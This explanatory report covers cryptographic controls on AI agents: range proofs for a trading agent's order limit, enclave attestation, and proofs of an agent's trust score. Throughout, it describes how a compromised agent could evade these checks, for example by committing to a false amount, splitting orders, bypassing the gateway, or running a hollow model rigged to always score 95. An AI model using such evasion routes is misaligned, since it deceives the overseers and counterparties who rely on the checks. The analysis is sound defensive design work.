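The second row is an order that exceeds the limit. The third shows why $v$ needs its own proof. Without one, the agent could commit to a negative amount. If both numbers are in range, their sum is at most 30, which is too small to wrap around. So $v + d = 10$ in ordinary arithmetic, and because $d$ isn't negative, $v$ can't exceed 10.

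The prototype uses $n = 32$, which allows amounts up to about 42.9 million dollars. For the real order, $d$ is 265,000,000 cents. For an order of 12.5 million dollars, $d$ would be −250,000,000 cents, which wraps around to a 76-digit number, far out of range.

### How a range proof works

Gopalakrishna built two versions of the proof. In the slower one, which is easier to follow, the agent writes $v$ in binary, so 7 becomes 0111, and commits to each digit separately. The commitments must satisfy $C = C_0 + 2C_1 + 4C_2 + 8C_3$, and the agent proves that each digit is 0 or 1. A four-digit binary number can't be greater than 15.

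If a digit is 0, its commitment is $rH$. If it is 1, subtracting $G$ leaves $rH$. To prove that it knows $r$ for some point $P = rH$, the agent can use a method due to Schnorr:

1. The agent picks a random $w$ and sends $A = wH$.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge $e$.
3. The agent replies with $z = w + er$.
4. The verifier checks that $zH = A + eP$.

On the clock with 101 hours, let $r = 12$, so $P = 40$. With $w = 20$ and $e = 3$, the agent sends $A = 33$ and $z = 56$, and both sides of the check equal 52. The random $w$ keeps $r$ hidden. An agent that doesn't know $r$ can pass only if it knows $e$ before it sends $A$, because it can then pick $z$ first and calculate an $A$ that fits.

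To prove that a digit is 0 or 1, the agent runs Schnorr's method for both values and fakes the false one by choosing its challenge beforehand. The two challenges must add up to the verifier's $e$, so the agent can fake only one, and the verifier can't tell which.

The agent can compute the challenge $e$ itself, without waiting for the verifier, by hashing the statement and everything it would have sent so far. This technique is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

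The faster version uses a method that Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017), in *Bulletproofs*, introduced for hiding the amounts of cryptocurrency payments. It treats the digits as a list and proves one statement about the whole list. In each round, a challenge is used to combine the two halves of the list into one list of half the length, and the proof gains two curve points. A list of 32 digits needs five rounds. With nine further elements and 32 bytes for each element, the size is

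$$(2 \log_2 32 + 9) \times 32 = 608 \text{ bytes}.$$

Some other proof systems need secret setup values that somebody must create and then destroy, but this one doesn't.

### One proof for one order

A proof that some amount is below 10 million would be dangerous if the agent could reuse it for another order. The gateway therefore issues a nonce for each request, and the hash that produces $e$ also covers the nonce, the names of both agents, the order's reference, and the rule's name and version. If any of these changes, so does $e$, and the check fails. For example, if the limit drops to 5 million, the rule's version changes and proofs made under the old limit no longer pass.

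*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) explains that if the proof weren't linked to the agent's identity, another agent could present it as its own, and if it weren't linked to the request, it could authorise a different action. The paper also points out that, even with these links, an agent may prove that one request satisfies the policy and then carry out a different one.

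The trading agent could, for example, prove that 7.35 million is within the limit and then send the broker an order for 12.5 million under the same reference. The broker has to see the real amount anyway, so the agent could be required to include $v$ and $r$ with the order. The broker's software would recompute $C$ and reject the order if the result differed from the commitment the gateway approved.

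An agent could also split an order for 12.5 million into two orders of 6.25 million, each within the limit. If the limit is meant to apply to the day's total, the gateway can add the two commitments and require a proof that the total is within the limit, since $C_1 + C_2$ is a commitment to $v_1 + v_2$.

### Who may write the rule

The trading agent must not define the limit, because a compromised agent could register a limit of $2^{31}$ cents, about 21.5 million dollars, and then truthfully prove that it complies. In the prototype, the team responsible for the policy signs each rule. The gateway checks the signature when the team publishes the rule and each time the gateway reads it.

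The risk agent shouldn't set the limit either. Each proof or refusal reveals whether the amount is below the limit, so the agent could find any amount up to 10 million dollars to the exact cent with 30 well-chosen limits.

Even a good rule fails if the trading agent can reach the broker without going through the gateway, because the agent then doesn't need a proof. Gopalakrishna therefore requires the software between the agent and the broker to refuse any order that arrives without a valid proof.

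### Speed and tests

On one virtual processor, the faster version took 6.2 milliseconds to generate a proof for a 32-bit number and 1.0 millisecond to verify it. These figures are for one range, and the limit requires two. By the formula above, a combined proof for both ranges is 672 bytes. It should take about as long as a proof for one 64-bit number, which took 11.5 milliseconds to generate and 1.8 to verify. This time is still negligible compared with a call to a language model. With the slower version, the whole exchange took about 1.5 seconds.

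Gopalakrishna also ran eleven adversarial experiments, and the system behaved as required in all of them. It rejected altered proofs, proofs replayed with a different nonce or rule version, and rules without the right signature. It also rejected 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof for a digit, which he rightly calls a sanity check, not a proof of security. In nineteen further checks, he sent proofs over MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. Neither protocol has a standard place for a proof, so he added an optional field.

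All of this comes from one author's prototype, and the measurements come from a single logged run. The timings are plausible because they agree with published figures for the same method, but they don't show how the gateway would perform under heavy use.

The code that verifies a proof can also be wrong, even when the mathematics is right. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025), a program on the Solana blockchain left one component out of the hash that produces the challenge. An attacker could have used this to forge proofs and create unlimited amounts of certain tokens. A researcher reported the flaw in June 2025, before any known attack, and the network disabled the program nine days later. zkSecurity located the flaw in an either-or proof, the type that the gateway's slower version uses for each digit. OtterSec (2026) got six proof systems to accept false statements.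 A company that builds such a gateway should use a library that outsiders have examined closely and install its security fixes promptly.

Since the design already trusts the gateway to verify proofs, a simpler gateway could read the amount itself and answer yes or no. The proof is worth the extra work if the gateway and its logs shouldn't hold clients' data, or if an auditor must check the decision later without seeing the amount. In the auditor's case, somebody has to keep the proof, because the log contains only its hash.

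### The source-integrity gap

Suppose the client's order is really for 12.5 million dollars. The trading agent can't prove that 12.5 million is below the limit, but it can commit to 7.35 million instead, and every check will pass. The proof shows that the committed value is below the limit, but not that the value came from the true source. Gopalakrishna considers this problem, the source-integrity gap, a more serious limitation than the computation needed to generate proofs, and he seems to be right.

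The simplest remedy is for the source to sign the commitment. He prefers to run the program that generates proofs beside the system that stores the orders. The agent never handles the amount, and the order system signs $C$. The gateway then has to trust the order system, which it already had to do if that system is the official record.

This helps only if the agent can't write to the source. If the trading agent enters orders into the order system, it can enter 7.35 million there too, and the system will sign a commitment to a false amount. The broker's comparison above is then more useful. A bank balance doesn't have this problem, because the bank keeps the record and the agent only reads it.

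The gap is also smaller when the verifier already has something to compare with. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) describes an agent that buys a document it has scored only in encrypted form. Scoring also gives the buyer a hash of the document. Before the buyer pays, the seller proves that the file on offer will decrypt to a document with that hash. The buyer then knows it will get the document it scored, though its contents may still be false.

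### Linking the proof to an enclave

Many sources won't sign commitments. For these, Gopalakrishna proposes running an approved program in an enclave and linking its remote attestation to the proof:

1. The gateway issues a nonce.
2. The program in the enclave reads $v$ from the source and computes $C$.
3. It obtains an attestation that contains the nonce and $\mathrm{SHA384}(C \,\|\, \text{rule} \,\|\, \text{version} \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{order})$.
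4. It includes a hash of the attestation in the calculation of the challenge $e$, and generates the range proof.
5. The gateway checks the attestation's signature, the program's measurement and the nonce. It then recomputes the hash from step 3, verifies the proof and records the result.

Without the hash in step 3, the agent could obtain a genuine attestation and attach it to a proof about an invented number. Step 4 adds the reverse link, so nobody can present the proof with a different attestation. Gopalakrishna considers both links necessary, but the second seems to add much less, because the gateway would already reject an attestation that names another commitment.

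The team that signs the limit also signs the expected measurement, so a compromised agent can't substitute a program of its own. But every new build of the program changes the measurement, so the team has to sign again.

Gopalakrishna tested this only with a mock attestation authority, which stands in for the hardware and has a root key anyone can derive. The tests show that the messages fit together and that the gateway rejects mismatched ones, but not that the system would withstand an operator who wants to cheat. Moving to real hardware looks feasible, since AWS documents fields for a nonce and additional signed data in its enclaves' attestations. But Gopalakrishna hasn't measured the overhead of checking a real attestation, which at several kilobytes would be much larger than the proof.

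Once the gateway trusts the enclave to read the amount correctly, it could arguably also trust it to compare the amount with the limit. The enclave would then sign a yes, with no zero-knowledge proof. *Attestable Audit* (2026) does this for private source code by running a security scanner inside an enclave. The attestation links the scanner's report to the code's hash without disclosing the code. Adding a proof makes more sense when the rule changes often or several parties want to check different rules against one record. *INTCC* (2026) combines the two methods. Attestation establishes that an approved program recorded what happened to some data, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the hidden record complies with the data owner's rules.

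### What the enclave must do about its own input

An attestation identifies the program that produced the commitment, but not where the program got the amount. According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, a Nitro enclave has no external network connection and can communicate only through its host. The agent's operator may control that host. If the program accepts any amount from the host, the host can send it 7.35 million, and the attestation and the proof will both be valid.

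The program therefore has to open an encrypted connection to the source from inside the enclave, so that the host only forwards data it can't read or alter. Gopalakrishna adds two conditions:

- The certificate or key that identifies the source must be part of the measured program. Otherwise, the host could direct the connection to a server of its own.
- Any password that the source requires must go only to an enclave with the right measurement. AWS's key service can enforce such a condition.

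The host can then delay or block the connection but can't change the amount. Gopalakrishna specifies this arrangement but hasn't built it. The physical attacks on enclaves would still apply if the operator had access to the machine.

### Judgements and traffic

This method suits rules that software can express as arithmetic or logic, such as whether an amount is below a limit, whether a country is on a list, or a combination of such tests. It doesn't suit a question like "Is this message appropriate for the client?" because the proof needs an exact formula, and there is no agreed formula for the answer.

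A company can still show how it reached such a judgement. As in Bicakci's proposal for grant applications, an enclave can sign a record that links the answer to the model and its inputs. In the design of *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a second model also checks whether the answer leaks any of the private inputs, and the enclave signs that verdict too. (Proofs that a model computed its answer correctly also exist, but they are far slower.)

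Even a perfect proof doesn't hide the request for it. The gateway sees which rule each agent invokes and when, and someone watching the network may be able to work out much of this. A sudden series of limit checks suggests that the firm is about to trade heavily, which a competitor might pay to know. The firm could send checks in batches or add dummy ones, but Gopalakrishna hasn't tested either. If the trading agent requests a check and then sends no proof, that also suggests the order was above 10 million dollars.

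## Can an agent prove its trust assessment without revealing it?

A trust assessment is an agent's own estimate of how much it should believe a source, expressed here as a numerical score. An agent can prove that it fixed the score in advance and that the score is above a threshold, without revealing the score itself. It is much harder to prove that the score came from a sensible assessment, or that it determined what the agent did. No published system seems to do all of this.

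Suppose a crane maker buys assemblies from the factory and wants to confirm that the factory's purchasing agent vetted the evidence about the bolts before ordering them. The agent gave the supplier's inspection log a score of 73 out of 100, and the factory's policy requires at least 70.

The factory could publish the score of 73 and the reasons for it, but this would help forgers, who could adjust a weak log until its score rose. The reasons could also expose a source. If an engineer at the supplier had warned the factory in confidence and the score had dropped as a result, the supplier might work out who gave the warning.

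### Public scores in ERC-8004

ERC-8004, a protocol that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, keeps public registries of AI agents and of feedback about them, so that an agent can look up an unfamiliar one before doing business with it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all the feedback in these registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 155,000 records. It found that 98.7 percent of the feedback on Ethereum, 99.3 percent on Base and 100 percent on BNB Smart Chain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

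The scores are also easy to manipulate. The registry's summary function averages the ratings that a caller selects, and the protocol hardly limits their size. To move an average of $n$ ratings from $m$ to $t$, an attacker needs a single rating of

$$v = (n+1)\,t - n\,m.$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would help little, because the median agent would still need only one more rating of 100 to pass 90. A rating typically costs about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

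Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to coordinated groups, because their accounts first received money from a shared source. This method could flag some innocent reviewers, such as customers of the same exchange, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The protocol's designers expected callers to choose which reviewers to count, and they expected other services to compute better scores. They also planned a registry for independent checks, but it had not launched on these blockchains when the study ended.

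The main problem is missing evidence, and a private score can be just as baseless as a public one. But a public score is easier to attack, because the attacker can read the current average, calculate the rating needed and immediately see whether the attack worked.

Another proposed standard, ERC-8126, is closer to what the factory wants. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining a risk score from 0 to 100 with zero-knowledge proofs for privacy. How useful such a proof is depends on what it establishes about the score.

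### Four separate claims

"The agent vetted its evidence" could mean any of these:

1. The agent fixed a score before it acted.
2. The score meets a stated threshold.
3. A stated procedure computed the score from this evidence.
4. The score governed the action.

Current methods can prove that the agent committed to a score and that the score meets a threshold. They can also prove which procedure ran, if outsiders or an auditor they trust can inspect that procedure. They can prove only in a limited sense that the score governed the action, and only if ordinary code makes the final decision.

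### Fixing the score and proving the threshold

The agent fixes its score by publishing a commitment to it in a transparency log. The log should accept only one commitment per order. If the log accepted two, the agent could commit to both 40 and 75 and later open whichever commitment suited it.

The agent can use the same kind of range proof for the threshold as for the trading limit. It proves that $s - 70$ and $100 - s$ are both at least zero, where $s$ is the committed score.

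The source-integrity gap is wider here than for a bank balance, because the agent produces the trust score itself and there is no official record to check it against. An agent that commits to a score of 95 for every document will pass every threshold proof, so the crane maker learns little from the proof unless it also learns how the agent arrived at the score.

### A public checker and a private agent

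The closest working system comes from March 2026. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address a developer who claims that a safety check, or guardrail, examines everything his agent writes. Users can't see whether the check runs, and the developer doesn't want to publish his agent. The system works as follows:

1. The developer puts a public program into an enclave. It contains the guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent.
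2. The enclave measures this program. The developer then loads his private agent, which isn't part of the measurement.
3. A user sends a request $x$. The program runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response $r$.
4. The enclave signs an attestation that contains the measurement and $H(x, r)$.
5. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, compares it with the one in the attestation, and checks the signature and the hash.

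Jin and colleagues tested this with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in Amazon's cloud. Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and responses 25 to 38 percent slower. An attestation took about 100 milliseconds to generate and 5 milliseconds to verify. The rented machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one, but the expense would rarely matter to a factory. The user's checks detected all 210 simulated attacks, which changed the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response.

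One of the guardrails was a fact-checker, which makes the experiment especially relevant to trust assessments. It extracts the claims from a response and searches the web for evidence on each. Its results on a set of test questions were modest:

| Verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The attestation proves that the fact-checker ran, but the fact-checker is mediocre. It caught 81 percent of the false claims but also rejected 39 percent of the true ones, and about a quarter of the claims it passed were false.

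The attestation also doesn't cover the language models that the experiment called over the internet or the web search that the fact-checker used. The enclave can show which services the program called, but the user still has to trust them.

### When the assessor must stay secret

Jin and colleagues' system uses a public checker to keep the agent private. The factory, however, needs the assessor itself to be private, which makes the attestation less useful. If the assessor's code is secret, the crane maker receives a hash but can't tell what code it represents.

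An enclave can attest that a program ran correctly while concealing the program, its input and its output, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. But if all three were hidden, the crane maker would learn only that some program had produced some score.

A reasonable compromise is to split the assessor into a public program and a secret part, though this has apparently not been tested for trust scores. The public program verifies the signatures on the evidence, loads and runs the secret part, and commits to the score. The secret part consists of the prompt, the factory's ratings of its sources and any specially trained model weights. The attestation covers the public program and includes a commitment to the secret part.

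The crane maker could then check that the same assessor had scored every inspection log this year, and that the factory had not switched to a lenient one for a favoured supplier. The crane maker still wouldn't know whether the assessor was any good, because an assessor prompted to give every document a score of 95 would pass the same check.

Somebody outside the factory has to vouch for the secret part. An auditor could read it and sign the commitment. Alternatively, the public program could run the assessor on documents with known answers, say 50 genuine logs and 50 forged ones, and attest to the results. Jin and colleagues mention earlier work that links a model to audits it has passed in this way. The factory must not see the test documents before it commits to the assessor, or it could add a rule that recognises them.

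Secrecy does have one advantage, which is that a forger outside the factory can't privately test forgeries against the assessor. The guardrail in Jin and colleagues' system is public, so a dishonest developer can keep testing misleading responses against it until one gets through. But the factory can still test forgeries against a secret assessor, and the factory is the party that the crane maker has reason to doubt.

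Even with a good assessor, the factory could cheat in two other ways. It could run the assessor repeatedly and keep the best score. If one run in ten passes by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 runs passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. To prevent this, the program can use random numbers that the factory can't choose and allow only one logged run per order. The factory could also show the assessor only the favourable evidence. The attestation would still accurately list what the assessor read, so the crane maker needs its own list of the expected evidence to spot anything missing.

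### Proofs of model inference

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the enclave. This kind of proof, called a proof of inference, shows that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. Unlike an attestation, it doesn't depend on the security of the hardware.

The prover first writes the model's calculation as equations over whole numbers. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of 4,096 terms needs 12. The verifier issues a random challenge in each round, and a prover that claims a false sum almost certainly fails. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

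The calculation behind the proof takes far longer than running the model, because it must account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected these reported costs:

| System | Model | Reported cost of proving |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens of input |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds for one inference |
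| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Up to 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.3 seconds per generated token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds per token |

A token is a word or part of a word. The figures come from different machines and security levels, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The 2024 and 2025 entries are useful mainly as history. The last row reports 53 tokens a second for a fairly large model, which would be a dramatic improvement, but the figure comes from a vendor's blog post that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

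Xia and colleagues also ran some of the systems themselves. With zkLLM's code and a 7-billion-parameter model, a proof took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens of input and 47.8 seconds for 2,048. DeepProve didn't run a model of that size in any configuration they tried. A factory that uses a small model as its assessor could therefore wait a minute for a proof before placing an order. It would probably prefer a larger model for judging forgeries, but proofs for larger models remain doubtful until someone confirms the vendor's figure.

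*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and connects the layers with a chain of hashes, so several machines can work on one proof. Wang projects that a proof for the small GPT-2 model would take about 14 minutes on one machine and about 2 minutes on 12 graphics processors, but measured only smaller pieces. The system is intended for audits and important decisions that can wait.

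NanoZK hides the model's weights and intermediate values from the verifier, and it can hide the input too. The prover still sees the input. That isn't a drawback here, because the factory is the prover and already has the evidence, but it would be one for a customer of a cloud service.

### Valid proofs about hollow models

The proof has the same weakness as the enclave when the model is secret. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a company can advertise a large model, run a small one and still supply valid proofs. The verifier knows the number and size of the model's layers but sees only a commitment to the weights.

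A layer in a typical language model adds something to its input:

$$x \mapsto x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Here LN rescales the input and $F$ is the layer's main calculation. If the company sets the weights in $F$ to zero, the layer passes on $x$ unchanged. Appending six such layers to a six-layer model produces a twelve-layer model that gives exactly the same answers. A second construction makes the model look wider by carrying several copies of the same numbers.

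In the test, the small model had 6 layers and a width of 512, and the advertised model had 12 layers and a width of 1,024. A genuine model of the advertised size took about three times as long as the small one to generate each token. The hollow model ran at the small model's speed, gave the same answers and passed verification. Gong and colleagues stress that the proof system works correctly. It proves that the output follows from the committed weights, but not that those weights are useful.

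For trust scores, the result suggests something worse than a model that is too small. The rescaling step before a model's output has the form

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are among the hidden weights. If the factory sets $\gamma$ to zero, the result is $\beta$ for every input. It can then choose $\beta$ so that the model always answers "95". The factory could prove honestly that this model had read the inspection log and scored it 95. This example is an extrapolation from the hollow-model attack and not one of its tests.

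The attack doesn't apply in the same way to public weights, which Gong and colleagues leave outside their study. A factory could use a well-known open model and prove that its weights match the published ones, keeping only the prompt and the source ratings secret. The proof would rule out a hollow model, but an auditor would still have to look for a prompt that tells the model to give a 95.

### What yes-or-no answers reveal

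Suppose the assessor is excellent and every proof is sound. As with the trading limit, the answers can still give away the number if the crane maker's agent may choose the threshold. Each answer can roughly halve the number of possible scores. There are 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, so $\lceil \log_2 101 \rceil = 7$ questions are always enough. For the score of 73, they could be:

| Is the score at least… | Answer | Scores still possible |
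|---|---|---|
| 50? | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| 75? | No | 50 to 74 |
| 62? | Yes | 62 to 74 |
| 68? | Yes | 68 to 74 |
| 71? | Yes | 71 to 74 |
| 73? | Yes | 73 or 74 |
| 74? | No | 73 |

Seven answers together reveal the full trust assessment, even though each proof reveals only its own answer. The factory should therefore fix the threshold in its policy and refuse to answer for any other threshold.

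Even pass-or-fail answers based on one fixed threshold help a forger who can submit several documents. Suppose he has a fake inspection log that barely passes and contains ten convincing details, such as a calibration certificate and a named inspector. He submits ten more versions, each with one detail missing. If each detail affects the score separately, he can tell from the ten answers which details he needs, without testing all 1,024 possible combinations.

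*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* assumes attackers of this kind, who know the defence and use a model's responses to improve their next attempt. It also points out that a model inside an enclave can leak secret inputs in its output. The factory's assessor should therefore give outsiders only a yes or no, because a reason such as "a warning from inside the plant" would expose the engineer.

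The forger may not need to see a proof to learn the result. If the factory orders only from suppliers whose logs pass, a supplier can tell whether its log passed by whether it gets an order. The timing can also be revealing. If the supplier passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday with the same log, it will ask who spoke to the factory in between.

### Query limits, delays and auditors

The factory can limit this leakage in several ways. These are inferences from how the methods work, and nobody seems to have tested them on trust scores.

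The simplest defense is to limit queries. Since $k$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ cases, three answers about one score leave about 13 possible values on average. But the factory also has to limit how many documents each supplier may submit. A forger can get around that limit by returning under another name, so the factory should count verified companies rather than email addresses or online accounts. It could also require a physical sample with each new log, which would make every attempt slower and more expensive.

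The agent can slow a forger down by publishing the commitment at once but proving the threshold only 90 days later. A forger who depends on the proofs then gets about four rounds of feedback a year. The crane maker can still use the late proof to hold the factory to account, but not to decide whether to accept tomorrow's delivery. The delay also achieves little if the forger can see who received the orders.

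A combined statement is better for many purposes. At the end of each quarter, the factory could prove that every log behind its 430 orders had scored at least 70. This would show the crane maker that the factory followed its policy without telling a forger anything about the logs that failed.

An auditor can see much more without making it public. The factory opens some of its commitments to the auditor, who reads the evidence, the score and the reasons, and publishes only a conclusion. The auditor should choose the sample at random after the factory has fixed its scores, so that the factory can't prepare those cases. If 5 percent of the assessments are bad, a sample of 30 will include at least one with a probability of

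$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

The crane maker then has to trust the auditor's competence and discretion. This is a real drawback, but auditors are probably the best option here because somebody must judge whether a secret assessor is sensible, and a proof can't replace that judgment.

### A stated verdict and its effect

Even if the crane maker accepts that a good assessor gave the log a score of 73, the agent may have ordered the bolts because of a persuasive cover letter. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) suggests that this concern is serious. Kawada and Kellis studied how outside answers influence twelve models, in more than ten million trials across eight subject areas.

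In one example, a model has to compute $4 \times 28 + 15$, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. Separate trials tested whether a model can solve such a problem alone, whether it can judge a proposed answer, and whether it uses that answer. In logic puzzles, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In scientific problems, the rate reached 99.4 percent.

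Kawada and Kellis describe a model's response to evidence with a formula. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ beforehand, and $p(y)$ its probability afterwards. Then

$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w} \, e^{\phi(y)},$$

where $\phi$ is the push that the evidence gives to the proposed answer and is zero for all others. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has $w = 1$. In arithmetic, the models had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they discounted what they already believed. If a model favours its own answer by 9 to 1 and $w$ is 0.4, those odds shrink to $9^{0.4}$, or about 2.4 to 1, even before the push from the evidence.

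The experimenters also changed models' internal activations to find out what controls the final answer. In Llama, they could read from the activations whether the model represented an answer as valid, but changing that signal barely affected its decision. In Gemma, the corresponding change did affect the decision. When the experimenters altered an answer, a model's stated verdict could also change afterwards to match it.

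An assessor model may therefore write "73" without acting on it. This resembles the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an interval "unrealistically precise" and still moved most of the way towards the analyst's number. A proof of inference would show that the model wrote "73", but not how much weight it gave the log when it decided to order.

The result may not fully apply to the factory's agent. Kawada and Kellis asked for the verdict and the decision in separate trials, whereas the factory could show the model the score before it decides. Llama and Gemma also differed, so the answer depends on the model.

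An auditor could test whether a piece of evidence affected the decision by rerunning it with only that evidence changed. If the agent still places the order when the score is 40 instead of 73, the score did not determine the decision, and the auditor could test the log the same way by removing it. Because models answer partly at random, the auditor would need several runs of each version. An enclave could attest to these runs without revealing the evidence. The runs would measure how the agent tends to behave, but they would not prove why it placed one particular order.

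### Letting code make the decision

A more dependable solution is to take the final decision away from the model. The model can propose an order, but ordinary code compares the score with 70 and blocks the order if the score is too low. Methods that exist today could be combined as follows, although no one appears to have built the whole arrangement:

1. An auditor examines the secret assessor and signs a commitment to it.
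2. A public program in an enclave verifies the evidence, checks the assessor against the auditor's commitment and runs it once.
3. The program logs a commitment to the score, together with the hash of the evidence and the reference of the order.
4. The program signs the order only if the score is at least 70. The ordering system refuses any order without this signature.
5. The crane maker receives the attestation, and the auditor later opens a random sample of the commitments.

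The crane maker could then conclude that an audited assessor had scored this evidence at 70 or more before the order went out. It would still have to trust the auditor and the enclave. The enclave should run in an independent data centre because such hardware can be physically attacked.

Under this arrangement, a failing score blocks an order, but a passing score isn't necessarily the reason for one. If two suppliers pass, the model may choose between them because of the covering letter. The factory could give the score more influence by also using code to set the size of the order from it. If the rule allowed $1{,}000 \times (s - 60)$ bolts for a score of $s$, a score of 73 would allow 13,000.

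But anyone who knew the rule and saw an order for the full amount could work out the 73. The more closely a visible action follows a secret score, the more it reveals about that score. A sensible compromise is to use broad bands, such as a trial order for scores from 70 to 84 and a full order for 85 and above. The supplier would still learn which band it was in, and the factory would have to decide whether that revealed too much.
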